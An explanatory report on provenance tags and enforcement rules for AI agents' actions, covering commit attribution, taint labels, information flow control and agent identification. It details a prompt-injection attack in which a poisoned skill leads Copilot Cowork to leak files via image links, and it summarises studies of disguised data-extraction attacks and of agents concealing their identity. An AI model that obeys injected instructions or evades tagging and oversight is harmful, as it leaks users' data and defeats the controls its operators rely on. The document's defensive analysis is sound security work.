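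Products differ in how they credit the agent and the user. Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code by default adds a co-author line for the AI model, and it posts replies to reviewers from the user's account with a label in the text. Removing all attribution in Claude Code requires three separate settings. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits, which proves that the commits came from Cursor, but its documentation doesn't specify whether the agent or the person is the author. Farrag and Saber conclude that attribution is "a set of independent defaults rather than a property of the record".

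*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 13,617 commits that mentioned AI tools and found that only 31 per cent clearly stated that AI had generated or assisted with the work. The best predictor of a clear statement was which tool the developer used. Projects can override a tool's default through the instruction files that coding agents read. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that, among files with rules for commit descriptions, 7.4 per cent prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5 per cent require it.

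Asking contributors to disclose AI use doesn't guarantee that they will, either. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects that request disclosure and found disclosures on 4.56 per cent of the median project's pull requests in 2026. One person can also distort the totals. In one of the projects, a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use.

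Linux developers have argued about the purpose of a line disclosing an AI agent's help with a patch. An early version of *AI Coding Assistants*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version. On 1 July, Brauner (2026) submitted a patch to shorten this to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming products gave companies free advertising and added little useful information. The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line altogether because not everyone included it and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information (quoted in Pinchart's reply, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted to get people to follow the rule instead. He didn't care about the product's name and wanted only the "signal" that someone had used a language model (quoted in Koolstra's reply, 2026).

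Ryabitsev (2026) suggested a version closer to a step record, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to write it. The current Linux kernel documentation no longer mentions the "Assisted-by" line. It still forbids agents to add "Signed-off-by", the line that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code. A person must review everything the AI wrote, add that line, and take full responsibility for the contribution.

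## What delivery and sharing systems can do with the tag

Step records and co-author lines help people work out afterwards what an agent did. A tag can also prevent harm if software reads it before a message goes out, a link opens or an image loads. An enforcement point is software that reads the tag and decides what may happen next. It could be a mail server, a file-sharing service, a chat program, or the program that carries out an agent's tool calls.

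### A rule with five inputs

The tag tells an enforcement point who acted. That is rarely enough for a decision, because most of what agents send is harmless. A useful rule also considers the action, the recipient, the sensitivity of the data, and any taint label showing that untrusted material influenced the agent. It then returns "allow", "restrict" (the action goes ahead without some risky feature), "ask" (the action waits for a person's approval) or "block". A simple version for outgoing messages might look like this:

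```
actor is a person                               -> allow
data is secret and recipient is outside         -> block
context is tainted and recipient isn't cleared  -> ask
anything else an agent sends                    -> restrict
```

The software applies the first line that fits. If Alice's assistant sends a colleague the minutes of a meeting, the last line applies and the message arrives without outside images. If the assistant has just read a stranger's email and tries to send the project plan to someone who couldn't already open it, Alice has to approve it. The assistant can't send the unreleased accounts to a customer. The first line leaves Alice's own messages to any rules her employer has for staff.

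Simpler rules already exist. Administrators can hold or block every email Cowork sends outside the organisation, a rule based on the actor and the recipient. Google's confirmations depend mostly on the action.

Bob's mail server, at another company, has much less information. The message may include an "Agent-of" field, but the server can't determine how confidential Alice's employer considers the text or what the assistant read before writing it. Most of the asking and blocking therefore has to happen on the sender's side.

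### Seven treatments

A company could choose among several restrictions for tagged artefacts. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| Treatment | What the software does when an agent acted | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic loading of outside images | Shows a placeholder until the reader clicks | A reader who clicks |
| No login-free links | Refuses to create a link that works without signing in | Text copied out of the file |
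| Internal recipients only | Refuses addresses outside the organisation | Leaks through images in internal messages |
| Delayed sending | Holds the message for ten minutes so the user can cancel it | A message nobody checks |
| Visible badge | Shows the reader that an agent sent the message, and for whom | A reader who trusts the agent |
| Rate limit | Accepts 20 messages an hour | One damaging message |
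| Shorter link lifetime | Makes the link expire after an hour | An attacker who downloads the file at once |

Few of these controls are new. Many mail programs can already block images, and file services can make links expire. The tag would let a company apply such controls to agents but not to staff. For instance, SharePoint's download block currently restricts employees as well as Copilot. If SharePoint could identify the agent's requests, it could deny download links only to the agent.

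Windows already has something close to the first treatment. Since October 2025, File Explorer has not previewed files marked as coming from the internet. Microsoft (2025) explains that such a file can refer to an outside address, and that previewing it could leak a scrambled form of the user's login credentials. Users who trust the file can still open it or remove the mark.

### The Copilot Cowork attack under these rules

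In PromptArmor's attack, Cowork put login-free links into image addresses because the injected text said a service would turn the links into document previews. Nobody seems to have tested tag-based rules against this attack, but PromptArmor describes it in enough detail to work out where each rule would apply.

| Step in the attack | Rule that would interrupt it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
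| Cowork loads the poisoned skill | None that looks only at the actor | The injected instructions |
| Cowork obtains login-free links to recent files | No login-free links | Short pieces of text from the files, placed directly in an image's address |
| Cowork posts the message without approval | "Ask", with no exemption for messages to oneself | Everything, if the user approves a preview that hides the image addresses |
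| The user opens the message and Teams requests the images | No automatic loading of outside images | The links, if the user clicks to load the images |
| The attacker downloads the files | Shorter link lifetimes | Any file the attacker fetches before its link expires |

Either refusing the links or holding back the images would have stopped the attack as PromptArmor demonstrated it. Doing both would be sensible because, if a user clicks on a placeholder, the attacker gets only as much text as fits in an image address and no working links to whole files.

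Shorter link lifetimes would protect users who happened to open the message after its links expired. A link's lifetime starts when Cowork creates it, but the link doesn't leak until the user opens the message. With a one-hour limit, a recap that Cowork posted on Friday evening would contain only expired links by Monday. If the user opened it straight away, the attacker's server could still fetch the files within seconds.

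The other treatments would have achieved little. The recipient was internal, and one message is below any reasonable rate limit. A badge would have shown the user that Cowork sent the recap, which they knew because they had asked for it. A delay would have given them time to cancel the message, but they would have had no reason to do so, because Cowork's display of completed steps didn't include the message's text.

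An attacker who knew about these rules could avoid them by getting an agent to save private data in the user's own OneDrive, as in the attack that Heil summarised. This needs no message, image or login-free link, so a company would also need a rule for files that agents write.

### Why the model must not write the tag

These rules fail if a manipulated agent can leave the tag off. If the model itself has to add the tag when it sends a message, by filling in an optional field or writing a line such as "Sent by an AI agent", hidden instructions could simply tell it not to.

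*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that training the model to resist such instructions makes this less likely but can't rule it out. An attacker can imitate even the markers meant to separate trusted instructions from a stranger's text. Bhattarai and Vu want a trusted component outside the model to attach a tag that an attacker can't forge by writing text, and a conventional program with no AI model in it to check every action. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, the checker allows or denies it, and a third component carries it out.

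With this arrangement, a hijacked assistant can still propose a message but can't send it. The component that sends the message tags it according to which program made the request. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checker, so it fails if the agent can also open webmail in Alice's browser. It also doesn't cover harmful content in a message that the agent is allowed to send.

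Bhattarai and Vu's case is theoretical, but there is experimental evidence that checks inside a model are fragile. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that instructs the model to verify a person's identity and wait for consent before answering any request for information. Earlier attacks had extracted 1.9 to 3.0 per cent of the protected items. Three new attacks, which disguised the request, extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent. In one, the researchers invited the agent to fill in its section of a shared page, and it wrote down somebody's medical details because it didn't treat the invitation as a request for information.

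Shim and colleagues then built FlowSeal, which intercepts every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the model has detected a privacy problem. Leakage fell to between 0 and 3.3 per cent across eight attacks. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of its ordinary tasks, against 75.9 per cent with the best older defence. FlowSeal still uses a language model to compare outgoing text with protected records, but doesn't show that model the attacker's conversation. The tests didn't include prompt injection, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle the Cowork attack.

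### Taint labels and information flow control

An actor tag stays the same whatever the agent has read, while a taint label depends on the data and changes as the agent works. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, points out that unsafe behaviour can arise from what influenced the agent as well as from content. A polite email with an ordinary attachment may be dangerous because a stranger's text caused the agent to send it.

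Information flow control is a long-established way of tracking this influence. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* (2026) describes how to apply it to agents in three steps. First, software gives each piece of data the agent reads an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Second, the agent's output inherits these labels, so anything it produces from untrusted text is untrusted, and anything it produces from two documents may go only to people who could read both. Third, before each tool call, a conventional program compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, denies it or asks a person.

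In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with his unanswered email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of its reply are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send the reply to Marco by itself. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply. The labels here prevent an ordinary mistake rather than an attack, and an actor tag wouldn't reveal that mistake.

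#### Would labels have caught the poisoned skill?

Microsoft also gives a sample policy for posting in a Teams channel. It permits the message if only trusted data has influenced the agent, or if every member of the channel is allowed to read the content. Otherwise, it refers the decision to a person.

A similar policy could easily have missed the Cowork attack. The recap went to the user, who was allowed to read all the files in it, so it would have passed the confidentiality check. To catch the leak, the software has to treat an image on an outside server as a separate, public recipient. Microsoft suggests doing this for links that load from servers the organisation hasn't approved.

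The skill file creates a second difficulty because Cowork uses skills as instructions, and systems of this kind usually trust an agent's instructions. If the software labelled the skill as trusted, the sample policy would allow the message at its first check, before the check on recipients. To prevent this, somebody would have to decide that a skill from the internet is untrusted even after a user has installed it.

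#### Labels in products

Microsoft's work on these labels is mostly at the prototype stage. The command-line version of GitHub Copilot has experimental support for them, and developers can turn them on in Microsoft's toolkit for building agents.

A much coarser rule, closer to general use in Microsoft 365, stops Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat from using any email from outside the organisation in their answers. It is in public preview, and Microsoft plans a general release in late January 2027, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email*. Because Copilot can't use the outside sender's text, there is no influence to track, but it also can't use helpful messages from customers and suppliers. The rule applies to old messages too, so Copilot may answer the same question differently once the rule is on. Mail from a sister company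 counts as external even if the two companies have linked their Microsoft 365 systems.

### What the labels cost in completed tasks

If an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it does afterwards may count as tainted, and a strict policy would then stop most of its work. The Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, FIDES, that avoids some of this by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planning model receives only the name of a variable that holds the text, and it can pass that variable to a tool without reading the text.

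Suppose Alice asks her agent to check her latest three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to her calendar. FIDES puts the emails in a variable. A second model, which has no tools, reads them and answers only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", it extracts the date and the participants into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar. An injection in one of the emails could produce a false meeting, but it couldn't make the planning model forward Alice's files, because that model never reads the injection.

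CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, also hides untrusted data in variables. It is stricter than FIDES because its plan can't depend on what the agent finds while carrying it out. FIDES lets the planning model open a variable if it has to, but doing so taints the agent's context, and the policy then restricts the agent's later actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attackers' goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. A basic agent without policy checks carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES without checks carried out 21, and with checks it carried out none. The checks also stopped every attack on the basic agent, but at a high price in ordinary work. These are the percentages of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

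| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. In the travel tasks, the policy allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted data, so hiding that data helped little and confused the model. The model was GPT-4o, which is now old. With o1, a later reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

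The score of zero successful attacks depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so they knew in advance where the injections would be. A company has to guess where injections will appear and could easily overlook something like a skill file.

#### Fewer interruptions

The comparison also depends on how often agents need a person's approval, because many agents without labels have to ask before every important action. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) counted those requests on AgentDojo in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With o3-mini, a basic agent needed 48.2 approvals on average to get through the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8, with similar completion rates.

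Kolluri and colleagues' system, Prudentia, also gives the planning model the policy so that it can avoid unnecessary violations. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a piece of data as well as to approve an action. If a harmless email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of the tasks without human help, compared with 24.3 per cent for the basic agent. Kolluri and colleagues caution that labels can replace approvals only as a defence against attacks. An agent that misunderstands Alice's request can send the wrong file even if no untrusted data has influenced it.

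Two other systems rely less on someone labelling data correctly. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which doesn't depend on the model or its instructions being trustworthy. It asks the user whether a particular item may go to a particular outside party, and stores the answer for later tasks. Making a poisoned skill look trustworthy wouldn't help an attacker, although GAAP would still need to account for Teams messages being able to send data to an image server. GAAP protects only confidentiality, so it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting files.

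*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns which sequences of actions are normal for an agent from records of earlier runs, so nobody has to write the policy by hand. Forwarding an email and then deleting it, for example, is unusual and might be an attempt to hide a leak. On AgentDojo, Agent-Sentry stopped over 96 per cent of attacks while preserving up to 98 per cent of the agent's usefulness.

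### Using both kinds of mark

With only an actor tag, a company has to treat a safe recap and a poisoned one alike, either annoying users by restricting both or helping attackers by allowing both. A taint label lets the company restrict only the messages that a stranger may have influenced.

Taint labels also need the actor tag. Office workers read email from strangers all day, so a rule that held every message written after reading one would hold most of what they send. People can be deceived too, but they don't normally follow hidden text in a document as if their manager had written it. A combined rule could be quite simple:

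| | Only trusted influence | Some untrusted influence |
|---|---|---|
| A person acts | Allow | Allow |
| An agent acts | Restrict | Ask, or block if the data is secret and the recipient is outside |

Each mark also compensates for errors in the other. If the software wrongly labelled Cowork's skill as trusted, the message would fall into the "restrict" box, and Teams would still hold back the images. The actor tag is much easier to get right, because the software only has to identify which program made the request.

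#### The cost of reviewing messages

Suppose a company's agents send 1,000 messages a day, and the company holds them all for approval. At 15 seconds per message, reviewing them takes

1,000 × 15 = 15,000 seconds, or about 4.2 hours.

This is more than half of someone's working day, and a customer could wait all morning for a reply. The AgentDojo results give a rough idea of how much a taint condition would help. If the number of held messages fell in the same proportion as the approvals in Kolluri and colleagues' tests with o3-mini, the daily totals would be:

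| Rule | Messages held | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| Hold everything an agent sends | 1,000 | 4.2 hours |
| Hold only what fails a check of the labels | 672 | 2.8 hours |
| The same, with FIDES hiding untrusted text | 390 | 1.6 hours |
| The same, with Prudentia | 345 | 1.4 hours |

The benchmark counted bank transfers and other actions as well as messages, so a real office could get quite different results. An agent that answers customers reads untrusted email before almost every message it sends, so a rule based only on taint would hold nearly all 1,000 replies. Using the confidentiality label as well can prevent this, since a customer may receive information that they were already entitled to read. If 900 of the replies contained only such information, the company would have to review just the other 100, which would take 25 minutes. Reviewers could instead spend a full minute on each,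 and they are likely to check requests more carefully when they see fewer of them.

### The Windows "Mark of the Web"

Windows has used a simple taint label for many years, and security companies have measured how attackers responded when Microsoft gave it stronger effects. When a browser or mail program saves a file from the internet, Windows attaches a short record called the Mark of the Web:

```
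[ZoneTransfer]
ZoneId=3
```

The number 3 means the internet, 2 means a trusted site, and 1 means the local network. The recipient's computer adds the mark, so the sender can't simply leave it out.

Office uses the mark to decide whether to run macros, which are small programs inside documents. Criminals have often used them to install malware. According to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*, a marked file's macros run if the file is in a folder that the user or company has designated as trusted, or if the macros are signed by a publisher that the computer trusts. Otherwise, Office follows the company's policy. If there is no policy, Office blocks the macros unless the user has enabled them for that file before.

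Before 2022, the last step normally ended with a warning and an "Enable content" button. The new warning relies on the same mark but has no such button, so the user has to open the file's properties and select "Unblock". Computer Weekly reports that Proofpoint, an email security company, credited these extra steps with forcing criminals of every kind to change their methods.

#### What happened to macro attacks

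Attackers' use of macros fell about 66 per cent between October 2021 and June 2022, according to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. In 2021, Proofpoint counted almost 700 campaigns that used the main type of macro and nearly as many that used an older Excel type. Cybersecurity Dive reported that macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data by 2023.

Much of the measured fall came before the block could have stopped many attacks. The new default reached preview users in April 2022, but Microsoft suspended the rollout in early July, and most ordinary users began to receive it only on 27 July. Some companies waited until January 2023. Microsoft had announced restrictions on the two types of macro in October 2021 and February 2022, so attackers probably changed their methods in anticipation. Proofpoint also counted campaigns rather than victims, so its figures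 don't show that fewer people were infected.

Many attackers switched to other file types. From October 2021 to June 2022, campaigns using container files, such as ISO disc images and RAR archives, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175 per cent, and those using shortcut files rose by 1,675 per cent. Containers appealed to attackers because Windows marked the container but not the document inside, so Office treated the extracted document as a local file. GBHackers reports that Microsoft fixed this for ISO files in November 2022. By then criminals were also hiding malware in web pages attached to emails, and in early 2023 many used OneNote files.

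The problem with containers returned in 2025, when the archive program 7-Zip turned out not to pass the mark on to files it extracted from certain archives. Attackers had already exploited the flaw, according to heise online's *7-Zip*. IT-Online reports that in HP's data for January to March 2026, archives accounted for 38 per cent of malware deliveries and executable programs for 39 per cent. Macro attacks haven't disappeared either. HP Wolf Security (2026) describes one from the same period that used Excel.

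A file also lacks the Mark of the Web if OneDrive's sync program downloads it or a user opens it from SharePoint with "Open in Desktop App". Cowork loads its skills from OneDrive, so it probably couldn't rely on the mark to identify a skill that came from a stranger's website.

Attackers would probably respond to agent tags in a similar way, by moving to artefacts that the rules don't cover. PromptArmor's guide lists some candidates. Cowork can edit calendar invitations, which could carry data out, and it can display interactive cards whose buttons may send data to an attacker. If Teams held back the images in Cowork's messages but left the buttons on its cards working, an attacker could put the stolen links behind a button and wait for the user to click it.

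## Missing and false tags

The sample rule for outgoing messages allows whatever a person sends. If software treats every untagged message as a person's, it will also allow whatever an untagged agent sends. A verified tag is good evidence that an agent acted, but unless nearly all agents have tags, a missing tag is not good evidence that a person did.

### What a missing tag proves

Suppose a company receives 1,000 messages, agents sent half of them, and no person's message has a tag by mistake. These numbers are only illustrative:

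| | 60% of agents' messages have tags | 99% have tags |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged messages, all from agents | 300 | 495 |
| Untagged messages from agents | 200 | 5 |
| Untagged messages from people | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that an untagged message came from an agent | 200/700, or 29% | 5/505, or 1% |

In general, if agents send a share *a* of all messages and a share *t* of those have tags, Bayes' theorem gives

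P(agent | no tag) = *a*(1 − *t*) / [*a*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *a*)].

A tag is strong evidence that an agent sent a message, even if the software makes a few mistakes. If it wrongly tagged one in every 1,000 messages from people, a tagged message in the 60 per cent case would come from an agent 99.8 per cent of the time. A missing tag is less reliable as evidence that a person sent the message, and becomes less so as agents send more of the mail. If agents sent 90 per cent of it and 99 per cent of their messages had tags, about 8 per cent of untagged messages would come from agents.

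The average tagging rate also doesn't show who leaves tags off. Fraudsters have a strong incentive to do so. If a message looks like fraud, the recipient can therefore learn very little from a missing tag about whether a person or an agent sent it, even if nearly all honest agents have tags. A company can rely on missing tags much more for internal messages, because it controls which agents may sign in and how.

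### Why tags are missing or wrong

Signatures, platform-set tags and contract terms each help with some failures:

| What goes wrong | Signatures | Platform-set tags | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator never declares the agent | No help, as there is no tag to sign | Help if the platform recognises the agent's sign-in | Let the platform suspend the operator, once it finds out |
| A system along the way loses the tag | Can show that something changed, but usually can't restore the tag | Help until the artefact leaves the platform | Can oblige suppliers to keep tags |
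| The tag names the wrong responsible person | With an alignment check, catch an outside company that names Alice, but not a colleague who does | Help, because the platform takes the name from the account | Can settle who answers for a shared agent |
| Software tags a person's act as an agent's | No help, as a false tag can have a valid signature | Help if the agent has its own credential | Little help |

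An undeclared agent is the hardest of these to deal with because its email can pass every signature check. Google's ban on disguised agents lets it act against a developer only after it discovers the disguise. Tags are lost more often from files because many services remove metadata, and the loss is usually accidental.

A false tag that marks a person's act as the agent's does less damage to security than a missing tag, because the software only applies stricter rules than it needed to. But a dishonest employee could leak a file and use the false tag to blame the assistant. Investigators can check that claim against the agent's session records, which should show a model call for any action the agent took.

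### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), still the latest edition, documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept those that could work with little supervision, handle general tasks, and be used without programming skills. Each also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio. It excludes tools that only write code.

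Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent from public sources, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. The two disagreed on 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled those by discussion. The researchers didn't test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four developers gave substantive comments.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on local or home connections. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent.

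An agent may disclose more than its documentation mentions, and the identifiers concern visits to websites more than email. The Index also counts widely used and little-used agents equally, so its figures are not shares of traffic. But if agents sent half of all messages and only 7 in 30 of those had tags, 43 per cent of untagged messages would come from agents, and a missing tag would be only weak evidence that a person sent the message.

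Some developers also say an agent should be treated the same as its user. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that AI assistants "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch content for someone. Amazon has threatened legal action because Comet didn't identify itself as an agent.

### Inferring agents from behaviour

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested how well typing, scrolling and clicking distinguish agents from people. On its test site, visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Comet, made about 1,000 visits each. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times.

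The agents were easy to recognise. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the page. Some agents pasted text or filled in a field all at once, and those that typed were much faster and more even than the students. Wang and colleagues trained a program on 80 per cent of the visits to identify whether a human or a particular agent had made each one, and tested it on the rest. Its F1 score, which combines how often its answers were right with how many visits of each type it caught, was 0.999 out of 1.

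On a task the program hadn't seen in training, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. The score doesn't measure how often the program mistook a person for an agent, because confusing two agents also lowers it. Adding details of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, brought the score back to between 0.93 and 0.97. I expect these details to help less in ordinary use.

The students used their own computers, while the agents ran on a few laboratory machines or their developers' servers, so the program may have partly learned to recognise the machines.

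Wang and colleagues also tried Cloudflare's free protection against bots. It fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. Their own program needed about a minute of activity to reach its best accuracy with the browser details and about three minutes without them, and an agent can send an email faster than that.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that the clues come from the software that operates the browser, not from the AI model's reasoning. A fixed script that uses the same software would probably look like an agent too. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents behave more like people. Bob's mail server can't use this method because it receives only the finished message.

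### Proving that a known device is present

Most modern computers have a security chip with a unique key that never leaves it, and the chip's manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. In *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification*, Drake (2026) proposes that automated senders use such chips to sign their email. The chip creates a signing key and certifies that the key is held in the same device. The sender's program uses this signing key to sign the message and the time, and puts the signature and certificates in the header. The recipient's server checks the signature and follows the certificates back to a manufacturer it trusts, such as Intel.

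This proves only that the sending system had access to a genuine chip, not who wrote the message or where. In the first version, from February, Drake promised to show that an email "was composed on a machine" with a genuine chip, but dropped that claim in the April version.

The proposal also explicitly excludes personal email, because the chip's fingerprint is the same in every message and recipients could use it to track a person's device across all their correspondence. Drake therefore asks receivers not to penalise a missing proof if the sender seems human, for example because they send little mail and exchange replies naturally. A personal AI assistant that writes thirty emails a day could easily fit that description.

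The main benefit is that fake identities cost money. Drake estimates $20 to $2,000 for each one, while an identity that exists only in software costs almost nothing. If a spammer sent 10,000 messages from a $20 device before receivers blocked it, the device would add 0.2 cents to the cost of each message. That might discourage bulk spam, but it would hardly deter a fraud aimed at one finance department. An attacker who hijacks an honest company's agent pays nothing for the identity, because the company's chip signs the message.

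When an agent writes for Alice, the proof identifies the agent and its device but not Alice, so it would complement the "Agent-of" field. Drake offers a more private version in which an outside issuer checks the chip and the sender chooses which facts to reveal. Agents on virtual machines can take part, but they get a lower trust rating because whoever runs the machines can create new virtual chips at will.

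Drake's organisation, 1id.com, runs a working implementation. The April draft was an individual proposal without IETF endorsement. It expired on 31 October, and no newer version seems to have appeared.

### Proving that a person is present

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that would let people show that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that Alice is a real person, perhaps by asking her to appear in person, and gives her one credential. When she joins an online service, her phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid credential without revealing which one.

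The service knows Alice only by a pseudonym, which stays the same whenever she returns. It can therefore limit her to one account. Other services receive different pseudonyms, so they can't link her accounts, even if they compare records with the issuer. The scheme assumes that an AI can't pass as a person offline or break the cryptography. The second assumption needs regular checking as AI gets better at mathematics.

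A credential of this kind doesn't replace a provenance tag. It shows that a person obtained it, but not that the person took a particular action. If Alice let her assistant use her credential, the assistant's email could come with a valid proof of personhood. Bob would know that a real person had obtained the credential, but not whether that person had seen the email.

#### Privacy and exclusion

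Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in June 2025 to systems that allow each person only one identity. He argued that people who want to stay pseudonymous generally need several accounts. DL News quotes his warning that if everyone is known to have only one identity, "you can be coerced into revealing it". He also worried that technical flaws would shut some people out, according to Crypto News Australia's *Buterin Warns ZK-Wrapped IDs Aren’t Enough, Advocates ‘Pluralistic Identity’ for True Privacy*.

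Exclusion would be worse if mail systems treated every sender without proof of personhood as an agent. If people and agents each sent 500 messages, and only half of the people's messages came with proof, 250 of the 750 messages without proof would be from people. Until nearly everyone has proof of personhood, its absence is therefore weak evidence that an agent sent a message, just as a missing tag is weak evidence that a person did.

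Adler and colleagues accept that unequal access, threats to free expression and the power of issuers are serious risks, but reply that credentials need not involve biometrics such as the World project's iris scans. Several issuers could offer credentials based on different evidence, so people could choose an issuer they trust. Adler and colleagues also fear that without such credentials, services overwhelmed by AI would demand people's legal identities, which would be worse for privacy.

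Having several issuers partly answers Buterin's objection. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, so Alice could get three credentials from three issuers and keep three separate identities. This resembles the overlapping identity systems that Buterin prefers, although it would also let a spammer pose as three people. The reply is weaker on coercion, because unlinkable pseudonyms stop companies from comparing records but may not protect Alice from someone who forces her to unlock her phone.

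### Tracing an agent to its owner

In 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an attack by an autonomous agent. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) cites this case to show that the evidence is split between the victim, which can see what the agent did, and the company running the model, which can see which account made the model calls.

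A method first published in May traces an unknown agent to an account by planting a "canary", a distinctive signal, in something the agent will read. Suppose an unknown agent keeps pestering Bob's helpdesk. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, sends it a reply containing an unusual reference code. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code enters the model company's log. The authorised body then gives the code and the time to each model company, which searches the sessions active at that time. If a company finds a match, it can warn the account holder, suspend the account or, with the proper legal process, identify the holder.

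This works only if the agent uses a model hosted by a company that keeps logs linked to accounts and cooperates honestly. It doesn't work for an agent that runs on its owner's hardware. Somebody also has to show the agent the signal and know roughly when the agent read it.

#### How well it worked

When the operator wasn't trying to avoid detection, Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they had planted in conversations and in the server responses of a hacking exercise. Some codes in web pages disappeared when software extracted the text for the agent.

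Exact codes are unreliable against an operator who resists, so Chocron and colleagues also tested combinations of features such as tone, topic and page layout. They planted five features at a time and counted a session as a match if a detector found enough of them:

| Setting | Features needed | Marked sessions found | Found when the operator knew the possible features and tried to remove them | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
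|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active at the time, a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce 150 false leads. A stricter test requiring six of nine features would reduce this to about 20 but find only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues intend the matches as a list for investigators to review, and suspending every account on it would punish many innocent customers.

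The tests used artificial conversations, stored web pages and purpose-built exercises instead of a model developer's real logs. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

For office email, the method might work without contacting the agent again. If Bob gets a damaging reply from an unknown agent, a unique passage from his original email could serve as the code. But many office agents call the model through their developer's account, so the search may identify only the developer, who would then need its own records to find Alice.

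## What tagging costs legitimate automation

Spammers who never declare their agents avoid every rule that depends on a tag. The delays, rate limits and badges apply to honest operators, so a badly designed system mostly penalises the people who cooperate with it.

### Who bears the cost

Suppose Omar can't use his hands and works by voice. He dictates each email and names the recipients, and an agent operates Outlook for him. If his employer holds every message from an agent for ten minutes, all his email arrives later than his colleagues'. If he also has to click in an approval box, he has to make the movement he uses the agent to avoid. A visible badge adds stigma, since recipients may assume a machine chose his words or guess that he has a disability.

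Making Omar prove his disability to escape these rules would be intrusive. The rules could instead depend on how much the person decides, as they do in Wikipedia's bot policy. That policy classes tools that "leave the actual decision up to the user" as assisted editing, which normally needs no bot approval. Under the policy, when someone instructs a bot to make a particular edit, that edit should preferably appear under the person's own account. Office software could similarly drop the badge and the delay for anyone who supplied both the words and the recipients. The mail server should still record the agent and hold back outside images, because text from a stranger could hijack Omar's agent as easily as anyone else's. Any approval box should accept a spoken answer.

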